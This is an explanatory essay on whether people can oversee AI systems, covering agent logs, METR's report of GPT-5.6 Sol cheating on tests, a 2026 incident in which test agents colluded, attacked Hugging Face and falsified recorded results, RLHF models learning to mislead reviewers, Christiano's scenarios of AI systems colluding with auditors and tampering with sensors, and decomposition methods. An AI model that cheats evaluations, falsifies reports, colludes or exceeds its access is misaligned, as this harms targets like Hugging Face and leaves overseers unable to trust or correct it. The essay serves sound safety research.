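Pension funds and charitable endowments regularly choose specialists whose work they can't do themselves. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) studied 3,400 such organisations. The organisations tended to hire investment managers after several years of good returns, which then didn't continue. Those that fired one manager and hired another would have done about as well by keeping the first.

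A later study, *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2024), addressed the lack of a comparison case. For each of 5,245 hiring decisions, it identified the other managers who offered the same kind of investment at the time, typically about a hundred. Over the next three years, the chosen managers did 0.93 percent worse in total than those passed over. Public pension systems accounted for the whole gap, and other organisations' choices did no better or worse than the alternatives. Managers with personal connections to the organisation were 18 percent more likely to be hired, but they didn't earn higher returns. A single pension fund makes too few decisions to detect a gap this small.

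Many of these organisations pay consultants to advise them on whom to hire. A CFA Institute summary (2017) of research on US share funds reports that clients tend to follow the consultants' recommendations, and that there is no evidence the recommendations add value. The University of Oxford's *'Shining a bright light into a dark corner'* reports that two of the researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion about a consultancy that willingly gave them its data but then blocked publication.

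Company boards also have trouble separating skill from circumstances. *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2015) examined 3,365 departures of chief executives and found that boards were significantly more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the whole industry had done badly. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of dismissal. Some boards may have learned something from how their chief executive handled a slump, but others probably blamed theirs for bad luck.

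The investment studies are weaker evidence about human judgement than they seem, because managers may hardly differ in skill. If so, nobody could choose well among them, and an investor who picks a mediocre one hasn't overlooked a better one. The studies do show that experienced investors with a great deal of money at stake rely on past results that predict very little. These investors would probably judge an AI system the same way if it had three years of good results.

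### What a reviewer of a long run is given

Unlike with an economic strategy, a computer can record every step in a long run of actions by an AI agent. The reviewer may get a log of the commands and their results, the agent's written reasoning, the agent's summary, and the final state of whatever it was working on. The log is the most complete but can be far too long to read. The summary is short but may be wrong, as were the papers that reported experiments the agents never ran. The final state shows whether the requested file exists and works, but not whether the agent also copied a password or sent data elsewhere.

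OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that steps can each look acceptable yet add up to an outcome nobody would have approved. In an invented example, a company asks an agent to reduce its storage costs. At step 200, the agent sensibly excludes a folder of temporary files from the nightly backup. At step 3,000, it moves old customer records into that folder to free up space on an expensive disk. At step 8,000, it schedules a routine monthly job that empties temporary folders. The company then permanently loses records that the law requires it to keep.

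If the run has 10,000 steps and a reviewer reads 100 at random, the chance of seeing at least one of these three is about 3 percent. The chance of seeing all three is about one in a million, and the reviewer would still have to notice how they fit together. Reading whole runs avoids this problem but takes much longer. If a behaviour occurs in 7 percent of runs, a random sample of 42 runs has a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. If it occurs in only one run in 1,300, that chance falls to about 3 percent.

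### A measurement that depended on how to count cheating

Even a short question about an agent's actions can be hard to answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains how METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

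In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
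|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The usual rule depends on catching every cheat, because an undetected one counts as a success. METR concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, but OpenAI had supplied those scores. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, though METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

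METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it. METR says that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing began exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done.

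The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at a million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies used about $400,000 of computing and wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators couldn't check all of those either.

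Some of the errors they caught were serious. One copy overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected one.

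The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later supplied a broader set, and the investigators significantly expanded and revised their report. They learned only on their last visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent directing much of the work. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

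Random sampling did help the investigators check how complete their transcripts were. They picked 100 messages and looked for the transcript each had come from. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, though many transcripts had small gaps.

They were less sure that the transcripts were accurate. In at least 96, an agent had falsified the recorded results of some of its actions. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but subtler changes would have been harder to find, and their automated search had missed some cases they knew about. They also couldn't establish why many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, or whether the agents would otherwise have succeeded.

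The barrier was mostly time. The investigators believed a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the copies' mistakes. But they said they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Investigators who arrive after an attack know that something went wrong, but most people who supervise agents just approve one routine request after another. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising this way weakens the abilities that supervision requires. People get tired and stop reading what they approve, and they gradually lose the skill to judge work they no longer do themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge called the same problem an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare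 occasions when they have to step in.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train a system on the approvals of tired reviewers, the system may learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. These would make later reviewers less careful and their approvals even less informative.

The paper reviews earlier research and contains no new experiment. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from experienced programmers supervising coding agents, who took shortcuts such as assuming that an agent would follow its stated plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that people oversee agents imperfectly, but not that they get worse with practice. Other evidence is less directly relevant, such as the finding that people who used a language model to write essays had reduced brain connectivity. The evidence from the software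 company that doubled its output is mixed, since its reviewers let more changes through without comment but don't seem to have been laxer with AI-written code.

A better test would follow the same reviewers for months and measure how many planted errors they miss. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors as a safeguard, which would also produce this evidence. They also recommend regular breaks, practice without AI, and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's.

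Sceptics may answer that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and don't document a case of it.

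### The comparison with organisations

A sceptic can also point out that nobody follows all the work of a large organisation. The head of a hospital group can't perform most of the operations and never reads most patients' records. People govern such organisations by limiting what each employee may do. One person orders the equipment and another pays for it, large payments need two signatures, and outside auditors examine the accounts. Patients complain and sue when something goes wrong. None of this requires anyone to understand everything, and much of it would work for AI agents. A company can refuse to give an agent the password to its bank account even if nobody can follow the agent's reasoning.

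The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this reply. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access within days, long before anyone had worked through the transcripts. But a break-in harms someone who is likely to notice and has good reason to object.

But an organisation's controls depend on its people being reasonably independent. Two employees who want to steal money have to trust each other, and either can report the other. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they may make the same mistake or go along with the same bad plan. The agents in OpenAI's test were supposed to work separately, but more than 50 of them were exchanging messages within hours of the first post on their main message board. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack, so they relied on help that was not independent of what they were investigating.

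An organisation also usually has someone who understands each piece of work. An investigator can question that person, who may lose their job or go to prison for lying. With an AI agent, the person who started it may know no more about its 8,000th step than the investigator does. The investigator can question the agent, but has less reason to trust its answer.

Organisations also usually work slowly enough for their controls to be effective. An annual audit can catch a fraud that takes years to grow, but the agents' messages and the attack took less than a week. Companies could slow their agents down or make them wait for approval at important steps, but they would then save less time than they had hoped.

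People have governed organisations for a long time with only partial success. German bank supervisors, for example, had legal powers, access to the banks' models and the right to withhold approval until they were satisfied. The models they approved still understated the risk in every year that Behn and colleagues studied.

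## Would a perverse outcome be recognised as perverse?

The German banks' models erred in the banks' favour, and supervisors approved them anyway. Training could give AI systems similar faults without anyone intending it. Reviewers reward work that looks good to them, so training removes the flaws they can see. Flaws they can't see don't lower the reward, so training may leave them in place, and it will make them more common if they make the work look better.

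### What happens to the flaws that reviewers miss

Suppose a system produces 1,000 pieces of work, 100 of them flawed. Reviewers approve all the sound work and miss 10 percent of the flawed work. They approve 910 pieces, of which 10, or 1.1 percent, are flawed. Then suppose training leaves the number of flawed pieces unchanged but makes the flaws harder to see, so the miss rate rises to 90 percent. Reviewers now approve 990 pieces, of which 90, or 9.1 percent, are flawed. The system seems much better because its approval rate has risen from 91 to 99 percent, but it makes as many mistakes as before and reviewers miss more of them.

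If *f* is the flawed share of all work and *m* is the miss rate, reviewers approve a share *A* = 1 − *f*(1 − *m*), and the flawed share of approved work is *fm*/*A*. This assumes reviewers approve all sound work. If they rejected 5 percent of it, the flawed shares of approved work would be 1.2 and 9.5 percent. The assumption that *f* stays at 10 percent matters much more, because training might also reduce the number of flaws.

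| Situation | Flawed pieces per 1,000 | Miss rate | Share approved | Flawed share of approved work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 10% | 91% | 1.1% |
| Same number of flaws, better hidden | 100 | 90% | 99% | 9.1% |
| Fewer flaws, equally visible | 11 | 10% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Visible flaws replaced by sound work, hidden flaws unchanged | 10 | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |

Reviewers who know only that they approve 99 percent of the work can't tell the second row from the third. The last row shows that a higher miss rate isn't always bad. Reviewers miss every remaining flaw because training has removed the ones they could catch, but the approved work is slightly better than before. The harm depends on whether training replaces visible flaws with sound work or with hidden flaws.

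Rejecting visibly flawed work doesn't by itself favour hidden flaws over sound work. Suppose developers repeatedly train a system to imitate whatever reviewers approved in the previous round. If reviewers approve sound work and work with hidden flaws equally often, their ratio stays the same. But sound work may contain a stated doubt or a disappointing result, and reviewers may mark it down for that. If they approve 95 percent of sound work and 99 percent of work with hidden flaws, the ratio of work with hidden flaws to sound work grows by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, in each round. After 100 rounds it has grown 62-fold. A system that began with 10 pieces with hidden flaws for every 900 sound ones would then have about 620 for every 900, or 41 percent of the total. If the two approval rates were reversed, work with hidden flaws would almost disappear.

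Real training is less tidy, but it still matters whether work with a hidden flaw scores higher than the sound work the system could have done instead. This is most likely when the task is too hard for the system, because then there is little sound work to reward. Bowkis and colleagues rely on this kind of selection when they argue that errors in AI-generated alignment research will be hard to spot.

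### An experiment with real reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to observe this selection directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with RLHF and measured how well people could judge the models' work before and after training.

Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers ran this training with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. In the second task, a model wrote short programs and earned a reward for each program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this reward because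 people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. None of the reviewers knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after | All wrong judgements before | All wrong judgements after |
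|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The miss rates cover only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of work that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share that was correct barely changed. In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than a coin toss would have.

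The trained question-answering model backed its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence, including false statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so students relied on running tests. In one example, its program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 27 percent of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58 percent of the official tests, but it was clear enough for the reviewer to find the mistake.

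As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their work was correct. These models improved at the task, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors more convincing.

### What happened with a newer model

The question-answering results have since become much less convincing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that the training process had cut passages from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the versions, it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage. Because the system usually couldn't find the right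 answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, training could reward little except sounding right. In their own runs with this code, the model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only the version with the general reward and didn't repeat the human study.

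*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that shortened texts are common when computing power is limited, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates a human reviewer who has no time to read it. The critics also found that training had cut short about a third of the programming problems. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the programming result, so the programming evidence is stronger.

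The original question-answering experiment therefore provides little evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is more relevant to cases where a system can't do a task and its judge can't check the work, although the newer model didn't show the same effect there either. Both studies used models that are weak by 2026 standards, so neither can settle what happens with current ones.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives a system an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in products trained on feedback from users. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become too flattering and agreeable, partly because the company had trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's tests had looked good and trial users had liked the update, but the problem was obvious once many people had used it, and users complained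 within days of the release.

### Christiano's failure stories

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano worries about a world in which AI systems run so much that people can judge them only by measured results. He contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. Trial and error can improve persuasion because the result is easy to measure, but nobody can measure the help in the same way. Measured results can also mislead, since a police force can reduce reported crime either by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them.

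Christiano expects people to notice such failures at first and improve the measures. In his scenario, as the economy grows more complicated, they hand that job to AI systems too, which also pursue something measurable. People keep getting richer for a while, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. There may be no point at which most people agree that the system has failed.

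Christiano separately warns in the essay that some systems might seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training because good performance gets them more influence, and choosing systems that seem nice would then reward them for seeming nice. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He is somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually, since an early influence-seeker might be too unsophisticated to do well.

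*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano published in 2021, describes the loss of oversight in more detail. It goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems design factories, investments and weapons that people no longer understand, so people judge them by profits, popular products and the results of war games.
2. Some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist.
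3. People discover these frauds and penalise them. They also add auditors and cameras, so that systems learn to avoid anything that will later look suspicious.
4. AI systems take over the monitoring. Some warn about everything, others find nothing wrong, and people can't tell which warnings are real.
5. The monitoring finally fails without leaving a trace in any report, after machines have tampered with the sensors.

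The story allows for competent reviewers who catch the early frauds, so the fact that reviewers catch frauds today doesn't refute it. Step 3 is the doubtful part, because a system penalised for discovered fraud might learn to be honest, or might learn only to avoid fraud that someone will discover. Both lessons produce the same behaviour while the monitoring works, so success during that period doesn't show which one the system has learned.

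Christiano doesn't present the story as his main forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects. He has also said it is unrealistic for every machine to extend its training goal in such a natural way. He says the story would be much less frightening if progress were slower, because people would have more time to solve each problem. The story also relies on military competition to explain why frightened people don't shut the machines down.

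Recognising a perverse outcome late may not help much if people can no longer act on it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano compared delegating work to AI on this scale to having 100 billion employees who are collectively much more powerful than humanity. He said these employees could clearly stop people from reversing the decision.

### Harm without a thought of deception

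*Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book on AI risk, says that people are currently bad at reading AI systems' thoughts. It is responding to the hope that operators could catch a dangerous system by reading its internal activity, since a system with a harmful plan would presumably have to think at least once about deceiving them, and they could notice that thought.

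John Wentworth's objection would apply even if overseers were very good at recognising perverse outcomes. In the discussion of his *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), he argues that a system might do great harm without thinking about what people will notice. Someone building a dam that will flood a forest has no reason to consider how the bears there will react, let alone plan to deceive them, because the bears can't connect the flood with the dam.

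Wentworth raises two problems with asking the system whether overseers will be happy with the outcome of its plan. First, nobody knows how to train a system to answer such questions from what it knows, a problem the Alignment Research Center studied. Second, people might be happy with an outcome only because they never notice one of its effects, and they wouldn't know to ask about it. They could ask the system which questions matter, but they would have to judge that answer too.

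Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected that people will be watching for any attempt to seize power. If they miss one, the most likely explanation is that the system was working to keep them from noticing, which requires thinking about them. He suggested asking the system every five minutes whether it was going to disempower people. A system capable of doing so would probably know the answer, so a false answer would probably be deliberate. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, argued that the easiest way for a system to get more resources is to ask for them, which might reveal what it wants. If it chooses a harder plan, it has probably rejected the easy one because people would turn it off.

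Wentworth said the disagreement comes down to power, since he expects AI to be so much more capable than people that it can ignore their resistance. As long as people can still turn a system off, Shlegeris and Shah seem to have the better argument about attempts to seize power. But Wentworth's argument also covers harmful side effects that involve no such attempt. The engineers who introduced ozone-destroying refrigerants weren't hiding anything, so reading their minds would have revealed no deception. Similarly, the models that Wen and colleagues trained could have become more misleading without representing any intention to mislead.

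### The sceptics' replies

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that flawed goals lead to catastrophe this easily. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), she looks for weaknesses in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She argues that an AI system's values might differ only slightly from people's, and that a slight difference need not be disastrous. People's values also differ from one another's, and that doesn't usually lead to catastrophe.

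The selection argument doesn't show that hidden flaws would be serious. In the worked example, 9.1 percent of approved work was flawed, but each flaw might only make a program run slowly. To cause a catastrophe, hidden flaws would have to do great damage individually, or do damage together before anyone could respond. Serious damage is also harder to hide. A bridge that collapses attracts more attention than one that cost slightly too much. But people may recognise the damage too late to undo it.

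Grace also argues that the case for AI risk would apply to corporations too. Companies pursue profit, which isn't the same as human welfare, and can do many things that no individual can. Competition also rewards any fraud that auditors miss. Yet companies haven't destroyed the world. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that imperfect measures lead straight to disaster. It is weaker if AI systems remove what restrains companies, such as employees who can report a crime and regulators who can eventually understand it. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022) contend in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the risk argument avoids them.

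Grace argues that AI systems might learn human values as thoroughly as they learn human faces. Nobody could write a complete description of a face, and a face generated from a description that left out noses would look horrible. But AI systems trained on photographs generate faces with noses and everything else in place.

This is good evidence that a system can learn a complicated concept from examples. But a system that generates typical faces isn't searching for the image that scores highest as a face. In 2014, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that would score highly with a network trained to recognise objects. They found images resembling television static that the network labelled as a robin or a cheetah with more than 99 percent confidence. People would spot that failure immediately, but they might not spot a similar failure in an economic plan. Developers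 train language models both to imitate examples and to score highly, so both comparisons are relevant. How much each one matters depends on how strongly developers optimise for the score.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic, putting the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, quotes them in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* as calling it "a tail risk worth considering". They mainly argue that developers have far more control over an AI system than a parent or employer has over a person, because training adjusts the network's internal connections directly. If part of the network were working on a secret plot, training would tend to repurpose that part to improve performance. They also argue that models learn widely shared moral judgements from human text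 before they become capable enough to be dangerous.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having a network's numbers is very different from understanding them. Pope answered that his and Belrose's point had almost nothing to do with understanding, because training can change a network effectively even if nobody can read it. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, Belrose denied that the argument works only for language models. She thinks it holds wherever developers align a system by adjusting its internals in this way.

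Belrose and Pope have a good answer to the fear that a model will develop a plot that does nothing for its training score. Training may remove a hidden flaw that wastes the network's capacity, without having to search for it. But their argument is less reassuring about a flaw that raises the score. Direct control over the network then helps training strengthen the flaw, because training follows the reward that reviewers gave, not the one they would have given with better information. Learning what humans value doesn't prevent this either, because a model that has learned that its users want the truth may still earn more reward for a convincing answer.

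### How to tell a mistake from a perverse optimum

An ordinary mistake can get past reviewers without training having favoured it. A flaw is a perverse optimum if it is there because it raises the score. The difference matters because more training may correct ordinary mistakes, but it will tend to preserve or strengthen flaws that the score favours. Someone who has found a flaw can look for several signs:

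- **Effect on the score.** Correct the flaw and leave everything else alone. If the reward falls, training favoured the flaw. If the reward stays the same or rises, the flaw is more likely to be an ordinary mistake.
- **Change over training.** Compare earlier and later versions of the system on similar tasks. Ordinary mistakes should usually become rarer or stay about as common. A growing number of flaws alongside rising approval suggests selection.
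- **Where the flaws occur.** Mistakes unrelated to the score should turn up whether or not anyone rewards them. The German banks' risk estimates were lower for the same borrower when they affected how much capital a bank needed, which is hard to explain as carelessness.
- **Response to a new check.** If reviewers start checking something they used to ignore, a system that has learned to do sound work should still do well. A system that has learned to satisfy reviewers may develop similar flaws in whatever they still don't check, as the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts.

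None of these signs is conclusive alone. For example, flaws might increase because the tasks have become harder, and correcting a flaw might lower the reward because reviewers dislike the resulting longer answer. Training another copy of the model with a more accurate reward, as Wen and colleagues did, gives a better comparison.

When reviewers miss flaws because they lack time, developers can measure the problem by having experts review a random sample of approved work more slowly. In the worked example, experts who spent a week on each of 200 approved pieces would expect to find about two flawed pieces before training and about 18 afterwards. The approval rate would not show this increase. Developers also need to keep the expert judgements out of training, because otherwise the system could learn what the experts miss as well.

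If the experts lack the concepts to see a flaw, they will find nothing in either sample, though they may recognise it later, once someone has explained it or its effects have appeared. Reviewers recognised the holes in KataGo and the software defects as soon as somebody demonstrated them, so people can often recognise a perverse outcome after it has been found, but a reviewer deciding what to reward needs to recognise it before then.

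## Can hard work be broken into parts that people can check?

Sceptics of the risk argument can reply that people can split a large piece of work into parts, an approach called decomposition, so that no single reviewer has to recognise a flaw in the whole. If the parts are small enough, each may take only minutes to judge, and a flaw that readers would miss in a 500-page report may be obvious on one page. Some of the people most worried about AI risk, including Paul Christiano, have also worked on decomposition.

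### A tree of consultations

Suppose a city asks an AI system for a 500-page report on which of two tram networks to build. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use a similar example to explain a training method they call iterated amplification. One person's judgement of the two designs may be poor, and waiting to see how a network turns out takes about ten years. Their method goes as follows:

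1. A person receives the question "Which network is better?" and puts narrower questions to several copies of a model, such as which network would cost less and what could go wrong with each.
2. The copies answer, and the person combines their answers into a verdict.
3. Developers train the model to reach the same verdict by itself.
4. They repeat the process, with the improved model answering the narrower questions.

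At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to copy those answers. With the model's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. The question about cost splits into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question splits into questions about what similar projects cost. Eventually someone only has to read the price of a tunnel on a single page.

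If the model imitated each verdict perfectly, then after *n* rounds it would answer as well as a tree of people *n* levels deep. If everyone above the bottom level asks ten questions, the tree contains

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10ⁿ⁻¹ = (10ⁿ − 1)/9

consultations, which is 111 for three levels and 111,111 for six. Nobody has to assemble this team, because the model stands in for everyone below the person at the top. That person also decides how much damage to the landscape a cheaper network would justify. No outside score settles this, so the model has to learn it from the way the person combines the answers.

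*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which splits up the evaluation instead. Developers first train assistants for jobs that people can judge unaided, such as summarising a chapter or checking a table against its source. With the assistants' help, people rate whole reports on tram networks, and developers use those ratings to train the report-writing system with RLHF. That system can then help people judge something harder, such as a national transport plan.

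Leike and colleagues warn that the evaluation must cover every aspect of the work. If no assistant checks for noise, the system may learn to recommend networks that save money by running trams past bedrooms all night. A second agent could look for omissions, but it might overlook the same ones.

They also leave open whether mistakes accumulate. Suppose people at the bottom of a tree are wrong 1 percent of the time, and everyone above them asks ten questions and goes wrong if any answer is wrong. The error rate is then 10 percent one level up and 63 percent two levels up. If three people answer each question independently and the majority answer is used, the error rate one level up is only 0.3 percent, and it keeps falling at higher levels. Voting may help less when the answers come from copies of one model, because they may all make the same mistake.

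### Early experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial problems. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. A question about 32 shuffles can be split into where the item is after 16 and where an item in that position would be after another 16. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers.

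A hand-written program split up the tasks, and a computer could work out every correct answer. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments therefore don't show whether people can split up real tasks. They expect that people can, partly because organisations outperform individuals and the helpers only need to improve the answer slightly in each round.

Ought (2020), a research organisation, studied factored cognition, which means solving a complex problem by dividing it among people who each see only a small part. Participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews, seeing only one step of each argument and not the review itself. When they saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. They did better when the argument had one or two levels of supporting claims, because some of the false claims rested on a step that looked implausible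 by itself. Ought treated the analysis as exploratory and acknowledged limitations in its methods. The arguments were also far shorter than a 500-page report.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a more realistic test at OpenAI, which Christiano and Leike managed. The team trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages of novels, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. The people who supervised the training compared each summary only with the text or summaries it came from. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

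For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 percent scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than summaries written by people. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for any of the smaller summarising tasks, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary. The method saved a great deal of reading, but anyone who judged a book's summary only by the ratings of its parts would have overrated it.

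### Marking mathematics line by line

Mathematics is easier to divide because a solution already consists of steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark each step of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They collected 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model to predict the marks, a method called process supervision. Outcome supervision trains a reward model only on whether the final answer is right, so it also rewards solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

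The researchers used each reward model to pick one solution from many attempts at the same problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems. On 234 more recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it picked correctly 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the model trained on outcomes and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but training on steps also did better in a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both. An earlier study of primary-school problems had found little difference between the methods.

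Lightman and colleagues had no answer key for the individual steps, but the people marking them could usually tell whether a line of algebra was right. The researchers knew the final answers and used them to choose which solutions people should mark. They picked solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the model must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a simulation, a similar selection method made each mark about 2.6 times as useful. People judging an economic plan couldn't use this method to find its convincing mistakes, because they would have no known answer to check the plan against.

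Researchers have since tried to replace the people who mark the steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses marks from the proof checker Lean to train a model that reads ordinary written proofs. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a stronger model marks the steps after seeing the correct final answer. These methods are much cheaper than human marking, but each needs a formal proof or a known answer. They also may not work on harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that reward models trained on steps typically do badly on mathematics harder than the standard test sets.

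Work by AI agents is harder to evaluate. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. It proposes having a program check that each step has the declared form. Such a check could confirm that an agent supplied a date where the next step needs one, but not that the date is right.

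### A million steps without an error

A system of AI agents has completed more than a million steps in a row without a mistake (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models had failed beyond five or six disks when they tried to write out the whole solution at once.

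The researchers used a separate call to a small model for each move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and it had to return the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the probability that the right answer wins by *k* votes is

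1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*).

A system that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong has practically no chance of completing a million steps correctly without voting, but about a 99.9 percent chance if an answer needs a three-vote lead to win. Voting makes errors more likely, however, when the wrong answer is more common. If each vote has a 40 percent chance of being right, the right answer wins only 23 percent of the time with a three-vote lead and less than 2 percent with a ten-vote lead.

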